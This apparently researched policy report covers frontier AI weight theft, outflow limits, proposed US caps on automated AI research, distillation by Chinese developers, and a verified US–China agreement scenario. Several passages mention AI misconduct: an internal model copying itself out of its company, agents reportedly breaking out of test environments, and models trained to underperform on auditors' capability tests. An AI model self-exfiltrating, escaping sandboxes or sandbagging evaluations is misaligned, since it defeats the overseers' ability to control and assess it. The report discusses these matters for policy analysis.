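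Other incidents exposed information or access instead of weights. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private details of its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed the existence of its Claude Mythos Preview model, and later that month it exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic opened it to selected organisations, but this did not give the group a copy to run elsewhere. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats these incidents as a sign of weak basic security.

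Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in September 2026 that hackers with various motives were increasingly targeting AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. The American accusations in the article's title concern distillation, which doesn't involve stealing weights.

At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for records of every known attempt to access their model weights illegally. He also asked how they protect the weights from theft. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

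The small number of known thefts is weak evidence that governments haven't stolen weights. A criminal who steals a model may publish it or demand a ransom, while a government has good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim may never notice. Companies that do notice have commercial reasons not to announce it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would define the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody had yet used them to do harm.

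### Limiting and detecting outflow

RAND considered weights easier to protect than other secrets. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so copying it is easier to notice or prevent than copying a document. Most staff need to run the model but not to read its weights, so a company can give them an interface instead of the files.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights and requires two people to authorise sensitive actions. Under a limit of 10 GB a day, for example, a model the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) would take about five months to copy out. Anthropic expects its own limits to become low enough that even an attacker already inside its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights unnoticed.

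Limits on outgoing data are harder to set on a system that sends answers to millions of customers. A company could isolate a model used only for internal research much more strictly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies keep an inventory of their internal models and protect the riskier ones more strongly, at a minimum well enough to stop leading state hacking organisations. OpenAI already accepts this principle for models that reach the highest risk category in its safety policy, but a company may never test some of its internal models for such risks. The essay also warns that an internal model might try to copy itself out of the company, and limits on outgoing data would help against that too.

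Limits on data do much less to protect training methods, because a few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It defines five security levels for these insights and recommends dividing up knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. The highest levels could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might take years to prepare and need government support.

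Researchers who can't talk freely to one another will also make slower progress. A company that protected its methods against the most capable governments would give up some of its lead over them.

### Why a theft is hard to undo

A victim that discovers a theft can ask the thief to delete the model, but the thief can't prove that it has deleted every copy, and one surviving copy is enough to restore the model. Inspectors can watch a government wipe a particular set of disks, but they can't search every place where it might keep another copy.

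Confirming that every copy of a model has been deleted is difficult even without a theft, because training leaves many copies of the weights. Barnett adds that even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would leave some doubt, since someone might have taken the weights without the logs recording it. If the United States ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, China could not be sure that no copy remained, even if the company complied fully.

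Barnett concludes that creating a model able to automate AI research should, at a minimum, trigger monitoring of the developer's inference and of attempts to remove the weights. Even that could come too late, because the weights may already have been removed. In his ranking of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, he rates developing such a model as almost impossible to reverse and losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse.

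Enforcers would therefore have to control the chips that could run the stolen model. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or confirm that the chips run only approved models. Both require access to the thief's data centres, including small ones.

A thief that wants to do research quickly needs many chips, which makes it easier to detect. A project with 160,000 H100e would draw more than 100 megawatts before cooling, enough to show up in records of electricity use. Investigators who found the building would still not know which model was running there, because a data centre full of automated researchers looks much like one that serves a chatbot. A single server running a stolen model could stay hidden for years but would do very little research.

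### The theft in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China steals the model Agent-2 in February 2027 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field. Agent-2 is already speeding up OpenBrain's research. The Americans notice the theft and respond with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but these do little damage because China has by then gathered much of its computing power in one heavily protected zone. OpenBrain stays ahead with more chips and better models, but China remains close enough that American leaders are afraid to slow down. The scenario illustrates a forecast and is not evidence that such a theft will happen.

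The scenario's assumptions about chips can be checked. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expected the world to have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. China would have about 12% of that, increasingly in a single national project, and the leading company would have 15 to 20%. Dean estimated the world's stock at 18 million for the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later count of 20 million sold.

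Dean's figure for China looks too high for a secret project. Twelve per cent of 100 million is 12 million H100e. The projection in the previous section has 3.5 million inside China at the end of 2026 and 6.4 million two years later. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would bring China's share close to Dean's figure, but a government would be unlikely to put stolen weights on those.

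Dean also expects the leading AI company to use only 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superhuman AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, and 35% to run experiments. In his forecast, a Chinese project could run as many of these AI researchers with 8 to 10% of the country's chips, but it would need another 44 to 58% to run as many experiments. On these numbers, matching the leader's pace would take more than half of the country's chips.

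The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for pacing American companies would put most of the extra time late in an intelligence explosion, when a rival with a stolen model would also be most dangerous.

### How quickly stolen weights age

A stolen model is a snapshot, and its developer keeps improving the original. If the developer's software improves twofold every 11 days, as in Forethought's example, a six-week-old copy is about four doublings, or 16-fold, behind. Even without such rapid progress, open-weight models would match the stolen one in four to seven months if their current lag held.

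Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that stolen weights may also be worth less because the thief still needs computing power for inference. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the 160,000 H100e in the worked example would run about 870 copies instead of 87,000. But the model's developer would need 100 times as much inference too, so the state's research capacity would remain the same fraction of OpenAI's. Ord adds that heavier inference could help a thief that wants high performance on only a few tasks.

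Whether the stolen copy goes out of date depends mostly on whether the thief can train a successor. If a state divided its chips as OpenAI does, a training run that takes OpenAI three months would take almost three years on 160,000 H100e and a little over six months on 800,000. But a state could use a larger share of its chips for training. If final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, as Epoch AI estimated for 2024, they used at most 85,000 H100e for a year. A state with 160,000 H100e could repeat all of them in about six months if it did nothing else with its chips. It could also continue training the stolen model instead of starting from scratch. Moonshot took about three months to turn its own Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro by continuing its training.

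A state with China's chips probably has enough computing power to train successors to a stolen model, but it may lack the know-how. Chinese developers already train models about half a year behind the American frontier with far fewer chips than American developers use, so they must know most of the methods. Missing know-how would be a serious obstacle for a country with large data centres but no experienced developers, and its stolen model could be of little use after a year.

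A model that can do AI research may remove this obstacle, because it can write the training code and look for the missing methods itself. If the theft saved the state six and a half months and the pace of the first doubling held, the smaller project would double its software more than four times in those months and the larger project more than eleven times, compared with about twice at the early-2020s pace. Both project estimates rest on Forethought's guess that full automation makes progress eight times faster. In Tadepalli's model, a system that still leaves some research tasks to humans would speed up progress much less.

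Stolen weights therefore become much more valuable around the time models can do most AI research without people. A model stolen shortly before then would be an excellent assistant for about half a year, while one stolen shortly after could help build its successor. A cap on the company that trained the model would also keep the stolen copy competitive for longer, because the company's own models would improve more slowly.

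## A cap that binds only American companies

The US government could cap American companies without any other country's agreement, but companies elsewhere would be free to carry on. In August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter from employees of frontier AI companies, the AI Futures Project outlined how such a cap might look. The group spent about a week on its proposals and calls them tentative.

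The plan would begin with the simplest measure, a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government would then replace the pause with either minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research or a ban on using new models for AI research. Later it could cap risk, for example at less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors judging whether each company complied. The group thinks a risk cap would work best if done well, but would also be the easiest measure to abuse, because a hostile government could punish a company through the assessors' judgements.

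The strict limits would start around when AI can do all software engineering. The group's members have median estimates for that date between 2027 and 2030.

### What the auditors would check

In the group's example, a developer reserves at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves about 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors would work inside the company, with nearly the access of an employee, and check that the computing power listed as customer inference really serves customers.

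A developer could get around the customer share by having a cooperative customer use the model to generate training data, or to make thousands of attempts at practice tasks, and sell the results back. The group would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers do. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh.

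Safety research is harder to check, because most projects improve both safety and capabilities, and the company knows more about them than any regulator. The group would make the company publish its results and nearly all of its code. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then be funding work that also helped its competitors. But it might also keep its best code out of safety experiments, which would make them less relevant to its real models. The group would start with a minimum of 5% and raise it to 25% once the rules worked.

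Publishing results also helps developers the cap doesn't bind, since anyone with a hidden pool of chips or a data centre in China could read them.

To enforce a ban on research with models less than nine months old, auditors would have to inspect what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The group thinks they could learn to do this. The group would prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to exploit. The government would also measure the capabilities of unreleased models and adjust the limits accordingly. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests, but the group expects auditors to catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure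 the frontier.

### How much slower research would be

The AI Futures Project ran both proposals through its forecasting model, starting from the point where AI can do all software engineering. It assumed that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's computing power, so the company would in effect keep 10%. Under fixed shares, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak, and the group would rather have it later. The nine-month rule slows progress less at first and more as models improve, and it has a larger effect if an intelligence explosion is fast. The group expects limits on American companies alone to gain "at most a year or so", because China would catch up if the limits lasted longer.

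The research production model gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development in 2025, so a similar company's share would fall from 50% to 5%, or to 10% with the help from safety research.

| Computing power left for capabilities | Compared with before | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | 2.0 times as long | 3.2 times | 10 times |
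| 10% | A fifth | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 5 times |

For illustration, the group supposes that AI would need 1.5 years at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all intellectual work. With 10% of the computing power and λ = 0.5, this would take about 3.4 years. The shares could slow American companies by more than the group considers acceptable.

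The cap would hurt training even more than research. At the end of 2025, 5% of OpenAI's compute was 85,000 H100e, about what all its final training runs that year could have used. Repeating those runs would leave nothing for experiments or automated researchers.

A rule that reserves a minimum share of computing power for customers restricts research less as a company grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling every year. At that rate, 5% of it would equal OpenAI's original research budget after about 20 months. The government would have to keep raising the customer share to maintain the slowdown.

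The nine-month rule instead limits how often the feedback loop can repeat. Each generation of automated researchers would have to wait nine months after training before it could help with research, including work on its successor. A company could still make its older models cheaper to run and use the savings to run more copies.

### Who else could run automated researchers

The five best-equipped developers, all American, used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. A rule covering only these five would leave out smaller American companies, and possibly Microsoft and Amazon, whose own frontier efforts are of unknown size. The share of chips left out may shrink without any new rule. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI chips. Epoch AI calculates, as a naive illustration, that they would reach about 80% within five years if their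 computing power kept quadrupling annually while the world's tripled.

A less obvious gap is that the cap wouldn't limit what the developers' customers do with the compute they buy. Together, the five developers had about 6.1 million H100e, so a 70% minimum would reserve about 4.3 million for outside use. A customer that bought 1% of the reserved compute to run research agents, and rented the same amount elsewhere for experiments, would have about 85,000 H100e. That is as much as OpenAI would have left for improving its own models. The customer would lack OpenAI's training methods and couldn't change the weights of the model it was renting, but it could have the agents work on improving an open-weight model.

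The rules against buying AI-generated data wouldn't stop this, since they only prevent a developer from using its customers to get around its own limit. If the nine-month rule bound only the developer, it could even give customers better researchers than the developer has. The group likes that the public would get new models before the company's own researchers could use them, because society would have more time to respond. But a cap on automated research would then leave the strongest automated researchers for sale.

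Developers could check whether customers are doing AI research, much as they already look for customers who try to copy their models. They would have to distinguish a team training a rival model from millions of ordinary programmers. They also couldn't see what some customers were doing. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, and Epoch AI thinks this may add about 25% to the computing power that OpenAI uses. In China, resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, so a Chinese developer could use American agents for its own research.

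### What Chinese developers learn from American models

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. The first figure is how long ago the United States was where China is now, and the second is how long China would need to reach the present American position. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by a writer who uses the name scaling01, draws this distinction. The second figure can be longer because Chinese developers would have to make for themselves the discoveries they now copy.

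Distillation, training a model on another model's answers, is probably the most important kind of copying. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A developer that distils the finished model benefits from the successful attempts without having to run the failed ones. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own strongest model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

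Anthropic has published the most figures on this distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company accused Chinese developers of collecting 16 million exchanges with its models, 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it accused five Chinese firms of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes similarly.

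ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* (2026) cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would almost never let it pull ahead. The Information gave another reason, that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

Estimating how many months of progress distillation provides is much harder. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, the Washington think tank. IFP reasons that leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so they should have a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. The actual gap is six or seven months, and IFP attributes about six and a half months of the difference to distillation. It checked this against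 the few public experiments, including DeepSeek's. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, also estimates that the gap would almost double without distillation. But he was at IFP in August, when he and Tim Fist published *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

Other explanations could account for part of the six and a half months. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, or American ones may waste more of theirs. Graham Webster of Stanford writes in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that Chinese models "are not excellent only because of distillation". ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers are more efficient, since companies with more chips can run more experiments. It says the total benefit from following American companies is probably larger than IFP's figure, because Chinese developers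 can also wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less money.

Ideas spread even without access to a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several companies built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one. Knowing that something works gives other developers a reason to put effort into it, and a halt in the United States would remove that help too.

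Recent countermeasures partly test how much distillation helps Chinese labs. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and look for suspicious customers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99% less data. If distillation shortens Chinese labs' lag by half a year, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen within a few months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that the gap might grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. But the index had just changed its methods, and the US government had restricted access to rented chips at the same time, so reduced distillation may not be the cause.

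The countermeasures also leave out coding, the work that matters most for automated research. When a model writes code, many of its actions run on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record them. A Chinese developer can test the code and train on what works, without seeing the model's reasoning.

### How long the lead would last

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for Forethought, estimates American and Chinese research speeds from computing power. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as many chips as a Chinese rival and would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, so this is the usual formula with λ = 0.5.

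If Chinese developers could no longer copy anything, they would need about 12 months to cover six and a half months of American progress. The AI Futures Project also estimates a year, and IFP calculated 13 months by a different method.

The same method can estimate the effect of American companies keeping 5% of their computing power for capabilities. The table assumes that both sides normally use half of their chips for research and that progress is steady. For a pooled Chinese project, it uses the forecast in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, in which China combines 10% of the world's AI chips in one project and the leading American company has 15 to 20%.

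| Chinese side | American developer | Months to close the gap, λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Stops | 9 | 12 | 23 |
| One company | Keeps 5% | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Pooled national project | Stops | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Pooled national project | Keeps 5% | 19 | 15 | 14 |

With 5% left, the lead lasts between one and three years in every case, and whether China pools chips matters more than how much extra chips speed up research. These times are probably overestimates, because American companies would still release models that could be copied, and published safety research would help both sides. A pooled project would need nearly all the chips China can use, including rented ones, so Beijing could not quickly arrange the pooling that the last two rows assume. The table leaves out the theft of an American model's weights.

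ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restrictions on computing power or automated research would take away a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. It is more optimistic about delaying releases. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh material to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

### The dispute over going alone

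American officials mostly reject a unilateral limit. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead, according to Reuters reports cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, estimated the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours reports.

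A small lead could matter a great deal in a software intelligence explosion, because a rival that reached full automation a few months earlier could be many doublings ahead. If the American government waited too long to lift its cap, it might never recover the lead.

The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close to catching up. The capped companies would still have their chips, and could move them from serving customers to research faster than China could build new data centres. But training a new model would take them months, so the government would have to act well before China caught up, and it would have to know how good China's unreleased models were.

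Parrack argues that even if both countries had equally good software, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China because it has about nine times the computing power. He also doubts that going at full speed is the fastest way to make progress. In 2026 OpenAI lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents broke out of their test environments. Avoiding such setbacks could make up for some of the time lost to a cap.

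The group's strongest argument is that a company that slowed down and used the time to protect its weights could have a larger real lead when models become superhuman. American companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, so if a company races ahead, China may steal its best model soon after it is trained. Security would have to improve within the year or two that the lead allows. The highest level of protection for weights is still mostly a plan, and some measures for keeping training methods secret could take years, so the gain may well be smaller than the group hopes. But even partial improvements would help by making theft slower and more expensive.

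China might also choose to slow down, which is the first reason the group gives for pacing at home. Qi's article in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gives little reason to expect this. The Chinese experts it quotes think both American camps, those who want to slow down and those who don't, are trying to contain China.

Dario Amodei supports a slowdown but accepts that the size of the lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If every lead seems too small, a policy of getting further ahead before slowing down will never produce a slowdown.

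### Moves by December 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models. On 30 November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's.

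The wait is much shorter than the AI Futures Project's nine months and would slow the loop less. A company that trained models fast enough could still use four to six new generations a year in its research. But the shorter wait would leave the capped company with better automated researchers than someone who downloads an open-weight model, whereas a nine-month rule would not.

Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, during which it uses new frontier models only for safety and security research. It has also delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety research. Embedded auditors, as the AI Futures Project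 proposes, could check both the schedule and how Anthropic classifies its research.

In August IFP recommended that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare joint guidelines and ways to verify them.

A binding American rule could take longer than American companies' lead lasts. The AI Futures Project believes the government could impose limits today with almost no preparation. A reader replied on the group's blog that the Defense Production Act, a possible legal basis, is meant to increase factory production and would be a doubtful way to restrict data centres. Drafting a rule and answering public comments usually takes 12 to 24 months, and a single judge can then suspend it. A rule begun in early 2027 would take effect in 2028 or 2029, by which time some of the group's members expect AI to be doing all software engineering.

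## A hidden state project under a US–China agreement: AI 2040's Plan A

American companies can slow down alone only until Chinese developers catch up. If China accepted the same limits, that deadline would disappear, but each government would worry that the other was secretly continuing development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of such an agreement. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Its members put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group.

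### What the two governments would control

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and begin to enforce it fully in 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how the deal would work in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the two countries or in places they can pressure. Both governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to the factories. They would trace existing chips through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia, then move them to registered data centres that the other side could audit.

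Monitoring equipment in these data centres would show each government what the other's chips were doing. Alexander expects the equipment to take one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox put its initial cost at a few billion dollars and say it would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

Plan A restricts what registered chips may do but doesn't cap how much they compute. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI models may be and raise it together, while companies go on training and selling models below it. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling once it allows AI that outperforms top human experts, and they spend the following years using that AI for safety research. Monitors check inference as well as training to prevent anyone from using the best legal models for forbidden AI research.

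Companies would also have to publish their research, though not their models' weights. This would make better algorithms less profitable, because competitors would get them for free. The AI Futures Project wants progress to come from more chips instead, because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Each side could also destroy the other's registered data centres if the deal collapsed, which would give both a reason to keep it.

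### The 99% and the rest

Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Alexander reports the group's similar estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Large sites use as much electricity as a city, and sellers know who bought the chips held elsewhere.

The remainder grows with the stock of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, which agrees with the earlier projection from Epoch AI's figures.

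| Date | World stock | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| End of 2026 | 50–65 million | 500,000–650,000 | 750,000–980,000 |
| Start of 2029 | 200 million | 2 million | 3 million |

No single project could collect all of these chips, which would include those in servers at universities and small companies around the world. The AI Futures Project gives the covert project in its scenario about 500,000 H100 equivalents, or 0.25% of the stock in 2029.

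Even 500,000 H100e may be a lot for China to hide. Alexander describes China hiding 1.5% of its chips, and it would need 33 million for that to come to 500,000. The earlier projection has only 6.4 million H100e in China at the end of 2028, and 1.5% of that is 96,000. Smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e by Epoch AI's median estimate, could make up the difference. An American covert project could be much larger. If the United States still held 72% of the world's chips, hiding 1.5% of its chips would give it 2.2 million H100e.

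The 99% also depends on what counts as AI-relevant. The world's gaming cards have a combined peak speed of roughly 20 million H100e, a tenth of the stock in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a reason to leave them out. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and no government could link that many in secret. This is a good argument about training, but it doesn't apply to running many copies of a small model, because the copies don't need to be linked.

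### How long the hidden project would take

In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, it hides 500,000 H100e, about 200 times less than the roughly 100 million that were doing AI research worldwide before the deal. In a discussion under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a reply on the group's behalf says that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal, which implies about 15 million H100e for one of those companies. The time-stretch calculation gives a different answer for each comparison.

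| Hidden project compared with | Share | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading company, 15 million H100e | 3.3% | 2.8 times as long | 5.5 times | 30 times |
| All AI research, 100 million H100e | 0.5% | 4.9 times | 14 times | 200 times |

A reader of the scenario asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what companies would otherwise do in about one. In the branch without a deal, companies reach superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the agreement would have taken full effect. In the branch with a covert project, China seems to reach expert-level AI only around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044.

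The hidden project is better measured against a single leading company than against all the world's AI research, because competing companies duplicate much of one another's work. By the formula at λ = 0.5, the project would then need five and a half years to do one year's work and would finish around 2035. Measured against all the world's research, it would need fourteen years. The AI Futures Project answered the reader that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has far less of it. Its model shows a longer delay than the formula does, which several things could explain.

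Training is probably the most important. A run that takes the leading company three months would take the hidden project seven and a half years, unless better algorithms shortened it. The leading company would also have been adding chips. If its stock tripled during the year, it would do as much research in that year as in 1.3 years with a fixed stock (at λ = 0.5), and the hidden project would need about seven years rather than five and a half.

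The group may also assume that extra chips speed up research more than λ = 0.5 implies. A delay of 14 years on a thirtieth of the computing power corresponds to a λ of about 0.78, close to the 0.8 in the variant of Forethought's model where duplication wastes labour but not experiments.

Finally, the hidden project may start with weaker AI. Using Forethought's figures, a project of this size with fully automated researchers would at first progress as fast as the whole frontier did when humans were doing the research. A project that still had to build its automated researchers would be much slower, and its pace would depend on how many human experts it could hide along with the chips. Stealing the legal models would let it skip this step. To prevent theft, registered data centres in the scenario have outside connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards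 search everyone who leaves.

A decade is therefore a reasonable estimate for a project that starts behind and has to train large models, but five to seven years is also plausible. The group's interest in finishing the safety work by 2040 depends on how long such a project would take, because Alexander names a hidden intelligence explosion as one of the main dangers of going too slowly.

### Published algorithms

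Anything that companies must publish reaches the hidden project too. Plan A accepts that a new paradigm would go straight to covert projects and that nobody could take it back. It proposes that regulators steer companies towards progress that is harder to copy, such as large collections of practice tasks, software designed for particular hardware, and methods that work only at a large scale.

Efficiency gains would help a hidden project even without a new paradigm. It starts with a thirtieth of the leading company's computing power, so a 30-fold gain in efficiency would let it do what that company could do when the deal began. Tadepalli puts the recent fall in the inference compute needed for a given result at 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold gain takes less than four years. A commenter on the group's announcement doubted that officials could slow algorithmic progress by more than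 half, because regulators in many countries would have to argue over each new technique while companies went on using it. At half the recent rate, the gain would take seven or eight years, and the hidden project would get all of it without doing the research itself.

Publication may be only a weak deterrent. Another commenter argued that companies would still want to be first with a discovery. Someone who works on a podcast replied that Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project had heard a related argument on the show, that the freedom to publish is a strong incentive for researchers. Dean found it compelling and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

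One reader of the scenario would restrict the ideas themselves, as the United States has restricted research on military radar. Only researchers with a security clearance could learn of advances, and Chinese and American officials would work inside each other's laboratories. A commenter pointed out that both governments, the two best able to run a large hidden project, would then know every discovery. This secrecy would do more to stop smaller countries and private groups, which could use new methods to improve the open-weight models they already have. Plan A's rule on publication would help them do so.

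The group objects that restrictions on speech would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company's safety claims are true. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* similarly argues that publication would let people see which methods are frightening and stop using them. This would help control the registered data centres, but the hidden project could keep using methods that everyone else had given up.

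### A method that needs far fewer chips

Some critics expect a discovery that brings much more than a 30-fold gain. They think a different kind of learning algorithm, perhaps closer to how the brain works, could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then achieve little, whoever found the method.

The reply in the discussion under Mowshowitz's survey is that sudden improvements of this kind, which work with far less computing power than the frontier uses, have been rare. Researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success, and according to the reply, there is no reason to expect them to put much more effort into these designs under Plan A. A commenter on the announcement said, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. But researchers could have developed about half of the past innovations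 on Barnett's list with eight H100s.

Another commenter first dismissed the worry, then changed his mind. Plan A slows algorithmic progress while the number of chips grows, so easy discoveries are left to be made, and whoever makes one can use it on far more chips than exist today. But a hidden project has only its own 500,000 H100e, so it would gain less from such a discovery than a government that openly broke the agreement and took over its registered data centres.

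Hardware could cause the same problem. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thinks analogue devices could do the same calculations at least a million times as efficiently, and could run today's largest models on about 20 watts by the early 2030s. No such product exists, and the figures are extrapolated from laboratory examples. Alexander accepts the general point. Once someone can train a dangerous model on a university department's hardware, a few scattered machines will be enough, and two governments that don't trust each other will no longer be able to make a deal they can verify. He thinks that point is a few decades away at most.

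The hidden project could look for such a method itself. If Barnett's trend continued, the median innovation would need about 500,000 H100s by 2036. Until then the project could run experiments of typical size, though only a few at a time as 2036 approached.

### Chips that wear out

The same commenter who doubted that officials could slow algorithms said that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and that a covert project could not replace them. The inspectors in the chip factories are there to prevent the project from getting new chips.

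If a fraction a of the working chips fails each year, the share still working after t years is (1 − a)ᵗ, and research slows to (1 − a)^(λt) of its starting pace. The table shows how long the hidden project takes, at λ = 0.5, to do work that would take 5.5 or 14 years if no chips failed.

| Chips failing each year | 5.5 years of work | 14 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 years | 14 years |
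| 10% | 6.5 years | 26 years |
| 25% | 11 years | Never |

At a failure rate of 25%, the chips would do only about seven years' worth of work before the last one broke. Wear therefore matters little to a fast project but could stop a slow one. If nearly all the chips failed at about five years, as the commenter suggests, even the fast project would not finish.

A government planning to cheat could hide spare chips before the deal and leave them switched off. But the spares would have to come from the same pool as the other chips it hides in 2029, which would include smuggled ones from 2024 and 2025 that were already old.

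### If everyone else dismantles theirs

This commenter would go further than Plan A and destroy much of the world's stock of AI chips, along with the factories and machines needed to make new chips. He thinks rebuilding the industry would then take 10 to 20 years if the agreement failed, and that governments can control physical objects much better than research.

The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. A hidden project with 100,000 chips gains little while hundreds of millions of other chips are running legal models that are as good or better. If those other chips were gone, the same project could be the only one still advancing. In the scenario the group imagines, negotiations over restarting AI development drag on until 2040, and by then the hidden project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more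 efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

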